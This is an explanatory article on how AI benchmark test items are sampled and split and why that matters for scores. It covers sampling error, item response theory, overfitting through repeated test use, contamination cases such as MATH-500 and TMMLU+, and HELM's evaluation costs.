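# How test items are selected and split in AI benchmarks, and the trade-offs of selecting by difficulty or resource limits

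## What is a test set a sample of?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. For example, GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval consists of 164 short programming tasks. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a change in training helped.

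Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the answer key is the set of recorded correct answers or the tests used in their place. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into three operations: selecting items, scoring the model on each one, and aggregating the item scores. An ordinary accuracy score is the mean over every item in the benchmark, but the benchmark's builders had already selected those items. They may have taken questions that were readily available, reserved some for a development split, cut others to save money, or removed the ones that models found easy. These choices affect what the score means because hardly anyone is interested in only those particular items; people read 80% on 1,000 programming questions as evidence about programming more generally.

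### From a skill to a thousand items

A hypothetical benchmark called Ledger is meant to measure how well models keep the books of small businesses. That ability is the construct, the property a benchmark is supposed to measure. Nobody can observe it directly, so its builders need items whose answers depend on it.

The supply of possible items is practically endless. An item could be any bank statement to reconcile or any receipt to sort into a tax category, under rules that differ by country and change every year. The builders can't write all of these items down, so they collect what they can find, say 6,000 questions from past professional exams and a public accounting forum. Then they remove duplicates and questions without a clear answer, and draw 1,000 of the remainder to score models on.

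*Surveys and Experiments*, an online textbook chapter, traces this chain, familiar to survey researchers, from the target population through the sampling frame (the list they can actually draw from) to the sample. A mismatch between the population and the frame produces coverage error, and chance differences between the frame and the sample produce sampling error. Ledger's frame is the exams and the forum. A shoebox of crumpled receipts is in neither, so it cannot enter the test set, however carefully the builders draw their 1,000 items.

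*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its question writers therefore pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions has the same easy arithmetic, so its scores would not predict how well a model performs with larger numbers.

### Ways of choosing items

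In a simple random sample, every item in the pool has the same chance of selection. In stratified sampling, the builders divide the pool into groups, called strata, such as payroll, sales tax and invoicing. They then draw a set number of items at random from each group, so that a small but important group isn't left out by chance.

Convenience sampling means using items because they are at hand. *Empirical Social Science Research Methods*, a university textbook, classes it as a nonprobability design, meaning nobody can say what chance each item had of being included. Criterion-based selection keeps the items that satisfy a stated rule, such as every forum question with a single numerical answer. Such a rule is easy to repeat and check, but it changes the population. Under this rule, Ledger would be a sample of numerical bookkeeping questions, and its builders should describe it that way.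 Difficulty filters, which keep or drop items according to how often models or people get them right, are also criterion-based.

To see what builders actually do, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search brought these down to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of the rest, leaving 522 papers for 29 expert reviewers to sort by hand. One reviewer answered a long questionnaire about each benchmark, and a second reviewer mapped the answers onto a shorter list of categories. A benchmark could fall into several categories at once:

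| How the builders chose items | Benchmarks using it at all | Benchmarks using only this |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted (define a range of tasks, then pick within it deliberately) | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion-based | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 27.0% | 12.3% |
| Random or stratified | 17.1% | 7.0% |

These numbers are rough. The review's recommendations give 27.0% as the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling, but its results section reports that 12.3% used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which would total 39.3%. The coding of sampling methods was also unreliable. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their answers about sampling overlapped by only 37.8% on average. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.122, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce. Still, it would take a lot of miscoding to turn 17.1% into a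 majority. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies released on their own.

The team published its coding sheet on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The reviewers classified C-Eval, a set of 12,342 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, as a convenience sample. They put SWT-Bench, which tests whether coding agents can write software tests that reproduce a reported bug, under criterion-based selection. Its bug reports come from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. A convenience sample can still be good, and C-Eval benefits from the work examiners often put into covering a syllabus. But the examiners chose their questions to tell students apart, and a question that does this well may be bad at telling language models apart.

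### The margin around a score

Suppose that Ledger's 1,000 items really are a random draw and that a model gets 80% of them right. Another draw of 1,000 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far scores typically stray in this way from the value that an endless supply of items would give. With items marked simply right or wrong,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

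where *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of items. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, and a quantity of that kind has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, and the square root turns the result back into the units of the score. About 95% of the time the score will lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

At 80% correct, that margin is about 2.5 points either way with 1,000 items and 7.8 points with 100. Halving it takes four times as many items. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of eleven popular benchmarks. For a model scoring 80%, the formula gives a margin of 6.1 points on HumanEval, 5.6 on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 0.7 on the 14,042 general-knowledge questions of MMLU. A two-point lead on HumanEval is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better. Only 16.0%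 of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Two complications to this formula come up often enough to matter, and Miller (2024) works through both in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The first is that a model may answer the same item differently from one run to the next. Part of a score's variance then comes from which items the builders drew, and part from the model's own inconsistency. Running every item several times shrinks only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items, two runs per item cut the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in language education, follows this approach by running each task three times and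 including both parts in its standard error.

Items also often come in groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so the questions are not independent draws, and the number of items can considerably overstate how precise the benchmark is. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

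When two models answer the same items, many of the same items are usually hard for both, so a sample with unusually many hard items lowers both scores. The difference between the scores therefore varies less from sample to sample than their separate margins of error suggest. For this reason, Miller recommends computing the difference item by item.

All of these calculations treat the items as random draws from a larger population, which Miller calls "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about benchmark accuracy does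 not need to assume random draws, and the only remaining uncertainty is the model's inconsistency between runs. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. In those cases, one model did better on the 198 questions, but there was not enough evidence to say that it would do better on others like them.

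### Precise and wrong

The last few paragraphs cover only the effects of chance. A margin of error does not measure bias in how the items got into the pool.

In the Ledger example, if half of real bookkeeping consists of tidy problems and half of messy records, a model that solves 90% of the tidy items and 60% of the messy ones would succeed on 75% of real work. But exam boards like tidy questions, and 90% of Ledger's pool is tidy, so the model would score about 87% on a random sample from it. With 1,000 items, the margin of error is 2.1 points, so the interval runs from roughly 85% to 89%, and even its lower end is ten points too high. If the builders collect 10,000 items of the same kind, the margin shrinks to 0.7 points, but the estimate stays near 87%.

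Stratified sampling could correct this if the builders knew that real work splits half and half. They would draw 500 tidy and 500 messy items, and the expected score would be 75%. The margin would be slightly narrower than for a simple random draw from a balanced pool (2.5 points against 2.7), because the proportions of tidy and messy items would be fixed. Pollsters can look up the age distribution of voters in a census, but there is no census of bookkeeping problems, let alone of reasoning problems, so builders who want a representative sample first have to argue for some description of the population. Even the "random" benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues are random only in that their builders sampled from a task space they had defined.

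Educational testers, who have had these problems for much longer, distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is the consistency of a score. Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, a technical manual for American school tests, states that students of the same ability should get the same results whichever items they take. Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Ledger with 10,000 tidy questions would be very reliable. Its scores might also be valid evidence of skill at tidy exam questions, but they would be poor evidence of the ability to run a shop's accounts.

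Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a coding benchmark that produces stable rankings and passes every internal check. Its builders scraped the items from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data, so the scores measure memory of particular solutions. The chapter defines an evaluation as valid for a construct when the construct exists and variation in it causes the variation in scores. In this example, memorization causes that variation. No statistic computed from the scores alone could identify the cause, because different causes can produce identical scores. The chapter recommends gathering several kinds of evidence. The kind closest to item selection is content validity, which is whether the items cover the whole construct. Experts have to judge that by comparing the items with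 a description of the domain. A "reasoning" benchmark made up entirely of arithmetic word problems lacks content validity, however many problems it contains.

### Difficulty and information

Items differ in difficulty, so a model's average score on a subset depends on which items are in it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that a score on part of a benchmark mixes the model's performance with the difficulty of the questions in that part. The same model might get 60% on one set of 100 Ledger items and 85% on another.

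Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, tries to pull the two apart by placing ability and difficulty on one scale. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, a test-taker of ability θ answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% for a model one unit above the item and 88% for a model two units above. Plotted against the gap, the chance of success forms an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Given a table of which models solved which items, a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that fit it best.

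Very easy and very hard items are of little use for comparing models because the curve is flat at both ends. Suppose two models are exactly one unit of ability apart. If the weaker model solves half of a set of equally difficult items, the stronger one will solve 73%, a gap of 23 points. If the items are so easy that the weaker model solves 98%, the stronger one will solve about 99.3%, a gap of only 1.3 points.

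Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is how much an answer narrows down the estimate of ability. For a right-or-wrong item, it is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the answer. A steep slope helps, because a small change in ability then makes a visible difference to the success rate, and a noisy answer hurts. In the one-parameter model the slope happens to equal *p*(1 − *p*), and so does the variance:

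$$I = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

An item that a model solves half the time provides 0.25 units of information about that model's ability. An item that it solves 98% of the time provides 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. A hundred items at 50% would therefore give a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred items at 98% would give about 0.7.

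The same *p*(1 − *p*) measured the noise in a percentage score earlier, so a low value means both a precise score and little information about ability. Both are true because a narrow range of percentages near the top covers a wide range of abilities. A score of 98% on 1,000 items has a margin of under one point, but that margin still covers a wide range of abilities. This is the problem with a saturated benchmark, one on which leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Information also depends on which model is being tested. A weaker model may solve an item half the time that a strong model solves 98% of the time, and the item is then as informative as an item can be about the weaker model.

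Zhou and colleagues fitted a more elaborate IRT model to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 items from eleven benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely rose above 1.0 on their scale, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had estimated abilities well above 3.0. Twelve models is a small sample for this kind of estimate. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, so the gap must have widened.

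The one-parameter model assumes that all items distinguish strong from weak test-takers equally well. It also lets the chance of success fall to zero, although random guessing on four-option questions gets about a quarter right. The version that Zhou and colleagues used adds parameters for how well each item distinguishes test-takers and for guessing, and a ceiling on the chance of success for items that even excellent models sometimes fail, perhaps because the question is faulty. All these versions measure ability on a single scale, which suits a narrow skill better than a mixture of law, chemistry and code.

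Difficulty is also not a fixed property of a question. NIST estimated the difficulty of GPQA Diamond's questions from the results of 22 models and compared the estimates with the question writers' own difficulty labels, which ranged from undergraduate to expert level. The two were only weakly related. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged how hard their questions were even for people.

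## How are training, development and test splits made, and what happens when later benchmarks inherit them?

The builders of Ledger, the hypothetical bookkeeping benchmark, drew 1,000 items to score models on, leaving several thousand usable items that can serve other purposes. Builders of machine-learning datasets usually divide everything they collect into named parts, called splits, and reserve each one for a single purpose.

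### Training, choosing and testing

The model learns from the training split. Developers use the development set, or validation set, to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide how long to train it or which prompt to give it. They are supposed to leave the test set alone until they have made all their choices, so that the final score comes from items that had no influence on the model. A common division gives 80% of the data to training and 10% to each of the other two.

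Developers need a separate set for making choices because the best score in a group is partly luck. Suppose they try 50 versions of a model, each of which would get 86% of an endless supply of items right. On a set of 200 items, the 50 scores will scatter around 86% with a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the developers will pick the version with the highest score. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial built on made-up examples, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculate that the winner's expected score is 91.2%. On 200 fresh items, the same version's expected score would be 86%.

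A rough formula for the winner's score is

$$E[\text{best of } k] \approx p + c_k \times SE$$

where *p* is the true success rate, *SE* is the standard error of one score, and *c* is the average height of the largest of *k* draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With 200 items, the formula gives an inflation of 5.5 points for fifty versions (slightly more than the exact answer) and 3.8 points for ten. With 1,000 items, fifty versions inflate the winner's score by about 2.5 points. So a larger set lasts longer, and most of the damage comes from the first few comparisons.

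This calculation assumes that the 50 versions make independent mistakes. Variants of one model share many mistakes, so in practice the inflation is smaller, but not zero.

A research field can unintentionally overfit a public test set in the same way, because many groups try ideas on the same items and publish the ones that raise the score. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation published between 1981 and 2024 and found that overfitting through repeated use of development and test sets was a recurring concern. Their list of remedies includes a separate tuning set, which lets researchers adjust settings on one group of items and compare methods on another. It also includes the Ladder algorithm, a 2015 proposal for leaderboards that reveals a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, so submitters get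 no feedback from small lucky gains.

Baygin and colleagues take the strict view that a test set is no longer a test set once a result on it changes a later decision. By that standard, nearly every well-known benchmark is now a development set. Scores on these benchmarks still have some value, but small improvements are less reliable than the margin of error suggests.

### What is new about the test items?

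How builders assign items to splits determines in what sense the test items are new to the model. With a random split, the test set measures performance on more items from the same pool. For Ledger, that means more exam and forum questions of the kind it already has.

Random splitting can inflate test scores when items are related. If Ledger contains six questions about one company's accounts, a random split will probably put some in training and some in the test set. A model could then do well on the test questions because it learned about the company in training. A grouped split prevents this by putting all six questions in the same set. Builders can group items by patient, author, document or whatever else links them, so that the test set measures performance on new patients or new authors.

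Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, did this for a medical benchmark with 1,268 fictional patients. Each patient has a record of several hospital visits, and each record supplies several tasks, such as listing the patient's diagnoses or finding the evidence for one of them. A random split of the tasks could have put a patient's chart summary in training and the same patient's diagnosis in the test set. The team assigned whole patients instead:

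| Split | Patients | Tasks | Access to answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 200 | 1,859 | Open |
| Training | 800 | 7,619 | Open |
| Held-out | 268 | 2,536 | Only through the team's scoring program |

They also built each visit from a medical exam question and used each question for only one patient, so the splits share no source material. However, 54% of the diagnoses in the held-out split also occur in training. The overall held-out score therefore measures performance on new patients, many of whom have familiar diseases. Measuring performance on unfamiliar diseases would require scoring the other 46% of diagnoses separately. The 2,536 held-out tasks come from only 268 patients, so, like the questions about DROP's passages, they are not independent draws.

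Keeping related items in the same split can lower a measured score. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with two invented examples, which don't show how large the effect is in real data. In the first, with 400 eye scans from 200 patients, accuracy is 95.0% when scans of a patient's two eyes can land in different splits and 81.5% when they stay together. In the second, with three hospitals, accuracy is 93.0% when all three appear in training, but 89%, 80% and 61% when each hospital in turn is held out.

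The source of a text matters in a similar way. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, tested three programs that find the names of people, places and organizations in text. All three scored about 90 out of 100 on news, but 71 to 78 on telephone conversations. A single score for a random mixture of the two would mostly reflect whichever source supplied more of the text.

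In a chronological split, the training data come from before some date and the test data from after it. This suits any system that people will use on future material, because vocabulary, tax rules and prices all change. A random split would let the model train on questions written later than some of those in the test set.

Builders can also make the test set deliberately unlike the training set. A simple way is to train on short sentences and test on the longest ones. A more elaborate method, the adversarial split, represents each example as a point in space and looks for a test set far from the remaining data. Finding the most distant set would take too long, so in practice researchers pick a random point, use its nearest neighbours as the test set, train on everything else, and repeat this several times. Such splits measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar material, although the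 material may be unfamiliar in ways that no user would encounter.

### The argument over standard and random splits

Between 2019 and 2024, language processing researchers disagreed about which of these splits to trust. The argument started with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. Since 2002, researchers had compared taggers on one "standard" split of *Wall Street Journal* articles, with sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing.

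Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that the field had unconsciously fitted its methods to the sections used in the standard split. They chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018 that had each reported the best result of their time. Three failed to compile or run. The other six came out in their published order on the standard split, and every difference between them was statistically significant. They measured significance with McNemar's test, which counts only the words that exactly one of the two taggers being compared gets right. If the taggers are equally good, each should be right on about half of those words.

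Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 random splits of the same sentences and retrained the six taggers on each. Most of the ranking stayed the same. The newest tagger, Flair, was significantly better than the runner-up on all 20 splits. But the Stanford tagger, which had beaten an older one, LAPOS, by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, a difference of roughly 170 words out of 129,654, was significantly better on only one of the random splits. They repeated the experiment on OntoNotes, a re-annotated version of much of the same text, where the Stanford tagger was never significantly better and LAPOS scored higher on 14 of the 20 splits.

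Leads on the random splits had to meet a stricter threshold for significance, because with 20 tests a few would pass the usual one by luck. A lead could therefore miss the threshold on a random split but still be there. But the stricter threshold can't explain the 14 reversals. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow lead on one split may not hold on another, but it doesn't show that rankings in general are unstable, since only the close ones changed.

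In a follow-up, *Is the Best Better?*, Szymański and Gorman (2020) reached much the same conclusion using cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. They collected 200 measurements of each tagger on each dataset and estimated the probability that two taggers are equivalent in practice, meaning that their accuracies are within about 0.2 points of each other. This probability was 82% for LAPOS and the Stanford tagger. However, the Stanford tagger had a 77% chance of being better on words that did not occur in the training data, so the two probably do differ in a way that overall accuracy does not show.

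Scores in the first study were also slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick attribute this to shuffling individual sentences. For example, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the standard test set. When a random split puts sentences from that article in both the training and test sets, the tagger is tested on a word it was trained on.

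For Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, this kind of optimism was the main problem. People want to know how a system will do on text that it will meet later, and a random split only says how it does on the rest of the same collection. They compared several ways of splitting with results on new data from similar sources, such as tweets from the following day, or dispatches from the Xinhua news agency for a tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. To put different test sets on one scale, they reported the error reduction

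$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b}$$

where $p_s$ is the system's score and $p_b$ is the score of a trivial baseline, usually random guessing. A value of 1 means no errors, and 0 means no better than the baseline. Six of their seven tasks fit this scale:

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences as test set | Adversarial split | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
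| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random split overestimated performance on new data for all of these tasks and for the seventh, estimating translation quality. The adversarial split overestimated it on four of the seven tasks and underestimated it on three. Its estimates were closer on average, with a mean squared error of 0.011 against 0.030 for random splits, but detecting swapped words accounts for more than half of both figures. The type of split could also change how systems ranked. Removing one component from the tagger lowered its result on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new data from 0.927 to 0.930.

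Much of this argument depends on whether Xinhua text is a fair test for a tagger trained on an American newspaper. Søgaard and colleagues checked how different the texts were by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. It could distinguish the standard development and test sections of the *Wall Street Journal* 64% of the time, and the development section from Xinhua 69% of the time. By this measure, Xinhua differed from the development section only slightly more than the standard test section did. They concede that different annotators might explain the drop in tagging, but the other tasks have no annotators. They recommend collecting several independent test sets first, and using biased splits only when that is impossible.

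In *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, Liu and Dorr (2024) studied 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. The task was to divide words into their meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". For each language, they set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as new data, then split the rest into training and evaluation sets, sometimes randomly and sometimes adversarially. They trained four models on each training set and measured how well results on the evaluation set predicted results on the new words.

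When the new words were a random sample, random splits predicted the scores almost perfectly, as expected when every part of the data is a random draw from the same list. The more informative test used new words that Liu and Dorr chose to be unlike the rest. Random splits then missed the later score by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adversarial splits missed it by 0.09. This agrees with Søgaard and colleagues. But random splits were still slightly better at predicting the order of the models. They got it right 78.67% of the time, against 75.79% for adversarial splits. When the new words were a random sample, the figures were 91.47% and 90.26%.

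An advantage of one to three percentage points in a single task is small, and Liu and Dorr don't extend their conclusion to other tasks. Still, their results make the two sides of the argument look less contradictory. A split can be poor for predicting a model's score but decent for predicting which model will do best, since unfamiliar data tend to lower every model's score. Dhar and colleagues, whose review Søgaard co-wrote, conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

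### When models skip the training split

Each of these experiments trained its models on one part of a dataset and tested them on another. Most people no longer evaluate language models this way. A current model is trained on a large part of the web before anyone tests it, and evaluators usually give it at most a handful of examples from the benchmark. Moving a question from Ledger's training split to its test split would not change what such a model was trained on.

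Test items now need to be separate from everything the developer trained on, which outsiders can rarely inspect. An adversarial split loses most of its meaning, because an item far from Ledger's training split may be close to something on a tax adviser's website. A chronological split still works if the items are newer than the model's training data, but training cutoffs differ between models, so an item that is new to one model can be old to another.

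Narrow leads are just as much a concern here, but checking them takes less computation than it did in 2019. Gorman and Bedrick needed a computing cluster to retrain Flair 20 times. With a finished language model, an evaluator can resample the test items without retraining the model. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws 1,000 items from Ledger's 1,000 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the gap between two models. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the gaps shows how much the lead depends on particular items.

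The general warning by Søgaard and colleagues also applies. Resampling old items can't show how a model will do on new ones, and the only direct check is to write or collect new ones. The numbers they reported don't carry over, since they come from much smaller systems trained on single datasets.

Training splits are still used. Park and colleagues released the answers for their 800 training patients partly so that developers could use them for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and automatic scoring rewards its better attempts. Keeping training and held-out patients separate matters for these models just as it did in the older experiments.

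### MMLU's five examples

Most people who use a benchmark reuse its existing splits, often for a purpose its builders did not have in mind.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark and describes three splits of its multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects. The test set has 14,079 questions. The validation set has 1,540 and is for choosing settings, which is what a development set is usually for. MMLU's "few-shot development set" instead has five questions per subject, or 285 in all, that an evaluator puts in the prompt with their answers, as worked examples, before the real question.

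Later evaluations inherited this arrangement. For its HELM leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave every model the same five examples per subject. Using fixed examples makes the comparison fairer, though a different five might have suited some models better. *TurkishMMLU* (2024), a similar benchmark built from Turkish school questions, has its own development set of 25 questions in each of nine subjects, chosen to match the difficulty of the whole collection. Its prompts use five of these per subject, each with a different correct answer, to avoid biasing models toward one letter.

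Later work does not use split names consistently. The documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, lists MMLU's development split as the "train split". *ProDS* (2025), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses five MMLU questions per subject as its "validation set". The phrase "MMLU validation set" can therefore mean either 1,540 questions or 285.

This could affect scores as well as labels. If a developer uses the five examples to select training data, and an evaluator later puts the same five in the prompt, the model has already been tuned toward the examples in its prompt. The effect is probably small, since the test questions aren't used to select the data, but nobody would notice the overlap from the split names.

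EvalScope's copy of the MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, 37 fewer than the paper reports. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page lists 13,937 distinct question texts for those 14,042 questions. Some of the repeats may be different items, because two questions can have the same wording but different answer options.

### When the development set becomes the test set

Some benchmark builders publish their test questions without the answers, so researchers have to submit their model's responses for scoring. Test answers are hidden in both GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tasks, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Submitting responses is inconvenient, and scoring servers limit how often anyone can do it, so researchers tend to report results on the validation set, whose answers are public. A language model's reported HellaSwag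 score is usually its score on the 10,042 validation items.

The builders had set those items aside for making choices. If a developer still uses them that way, perhaps to compare several mixtures of training data, and then reports the winner's score on the same items, that score is biased upward, as in the 50-version example. With about 10,000 items this bias is small, at most about a point for fifty equally good versions. The public answers are a bigger concern, because they can end up in the training data. Hiding the test answers doesn't prevent this, because few people use the test set and the field has come to rely on the items with public answers.

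### How MATH-500 became a benchmark

The original MATH dataset has 12,500 competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an experiment on training a model to judge each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. To reduce the risk of overfitting to the 7,500 training problems, they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and kept the other 500, chosen uniformly at random, for testing.

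Other researchers then adopted those 500 problems as a separate benchmark called MATH-500. Running it takes a tenth as much compute as running the full test set. Because the draw was random, a model's expected score is the same on both, but the score on the smaller set is less precise. For a model that answers 80% of problems correctly, the margin of error is 3.5 points with 500 problems and 1.1 points with 5,000. By early 2025, leading models were scoring around 97%, or about 15 mistakes, and a one-point lead meant five more correct answers.

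OpenAI also released the step-by-step judgments from the experiment, which include solutions to the 4,500 problems moved from the test set to the training set. A developer who trains on these solutions can fairly report a score on MATH-500, but not on the original test set, because the moved problems make up most of it. Another developer could keep to the original split and never learn that a competitor had trained on those problems. The 500 remaining problems suited a training experiment in 2023, and Lightman and colleagues had no reason to ask whether they would separate the best models two years later.

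### Test questions in the wrong split

Splits can also leak when the same item appears in the data twice. TMMLU+ is a set of multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese, drawn largely from Taiwan's national examinations. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited it in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* while building a larger benchmark from the same source. They compared the text of each question together with its answer options, sorted into a fixed order, so a reprinted question counted as a duplicate even if the examiners had rearranged its options.

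The 23,072 rows contained 821 groups of duplicates, and 431 of these groups spanned more than one split. Of the 20,160 test items, 136 appeared verbatim in another split. Of these, 22 were in the training split and the rest were in the validation set or among the prompt examples, so an evaluator following the normal procedure could show a model a test question with its answer just before asking it.

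These duplicates hardly affect the overall score. They make up 0.67% of the test set, so a model that would otherwise get 80% of them right gains at most 0.13 points by getting them all right. The effect could be larger within one of the 66 subjects if the duplicates cluster there. The audit found only questions that match exactly apart from the order of the options, so any reworded versions would add to the 136.

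The likely cause is that examiners reuse questions. Huang and colleagues extracted 629,343 raw items from fifteen years of these exams, and 265,736 were reprints of earlier items. Randomly splitting a collection like that will put copies of the same question in different splits. The solution is to remove duplicates before splitting, or to keep all copies of a question in the same split. Huang and colleagues merged the reprints in their benchmark and dropped 2,948 items that matched TMMLU+ so that the two benchmarks would not overlap.

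### Public and private splits

A public split gives everyone both the questions and the answers. Outsiders can look for mistakes and study what a model got wrong, but the items can also leak into training data. The held-out patients in Synthetic Hospital are better protected because their answers are available only through the scoring program. Builders can also keep the questions private, but users then have to take the builders' word that the questions are sound. Even then, the questions are not fully secret, because testing a company's model normally means sending them to the company's servers.

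Scores on a private test set still become less reliable with repeated use. If developers can submit 50 versions of a model and see every score, the best score will be inflated even if they never see the questions. Some private leaderboards therefore limit submissions.

Having both a public and a private split makes it possible to check whether a model has trained on the public items. Suppose Ledger's builders randomly divide 2,000 items into a public half and a private half. A model that has seen neither should score about the same on both. If it gets 80% correct, the two scores should be within 3.5 points of each other about 95% of the time. A two-point difference could easily be chance, but a model that scores eight points higher on the public half has probably trained on those items or close copies.

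The check depends on the public and held-out splits being alike. Park and colleagues balanced the public split by patient difficulty and number of visits, but balanced the training and held-out splits by type of disease and number of visits. A modest gap between a model's public and held-out scores could therefore come from differences in the mix of patients. The training and held-out splits are a better pair to compare, because their distributions of disease types and visit numbers match to within one percentage point.

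## How do large evaluation suites cut down their test sets, and how much of this is documented?

Builders of large evaluation suites cut test sets mainly because of cost, whereas Lightman and colleagues shrank MATH's test set to get more training problems. A suite runs each model on dozens of benchmarks, and every answer costs money.

### What HELM cost to run

HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is a suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, used it to test 30 models on 42 scenarios. A scenario is a kind of use, such as summarizing news or answering questions about a passage, and usually consists of one existing dataset. The paper lists what each model cost to evaluate:

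| Model | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | 591,384 | $10,926 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 599,815 | $9,337 |
| ada (OpenAI) | 604,253 | $169 |
| OPT 175B (Meta) | 851,178 | 3,400 GPU hours |
| BLOOM 176B (BigScience) | 849,303 | 4,200 GPU hours |

A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The commercial models received similar numbers of queries, so most of the difference between $169 and $10,926 comes from what the companies charged per word.

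The paper reports a total of $38,001 for the commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. The individual prices for the commercial models add up to $43,230, which is $5,229 more than the reported total. That difference is exactly three times $1,743, the price listed for each of four models from Cohere, so the total probably includes that price only once.

HELM needed around 600,000 queries per model because a single test item can require many queries. It ran everything three times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time. It also tested models on altered copies of items, such as copies with typing errors, to see whether their answers stayed correct. In the search scenarios, where a model ranks passages by relevance, every passage needed its own query.

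### Where HELM made its cuts

HELM's best-known way of cutting its test sets is to cap each at 1,000 items. The development set of NaturalQuestions, a dataset of real Google searches, has 7,830 questions, and running all of them would have cost nearly eight times as much. The cap doesn't affect small datasets like OpenBookQA, which has 500 test questions on elementary science. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that testing on 1,000 items, with only three repeats, may leave some of their findings statistically insignificant.

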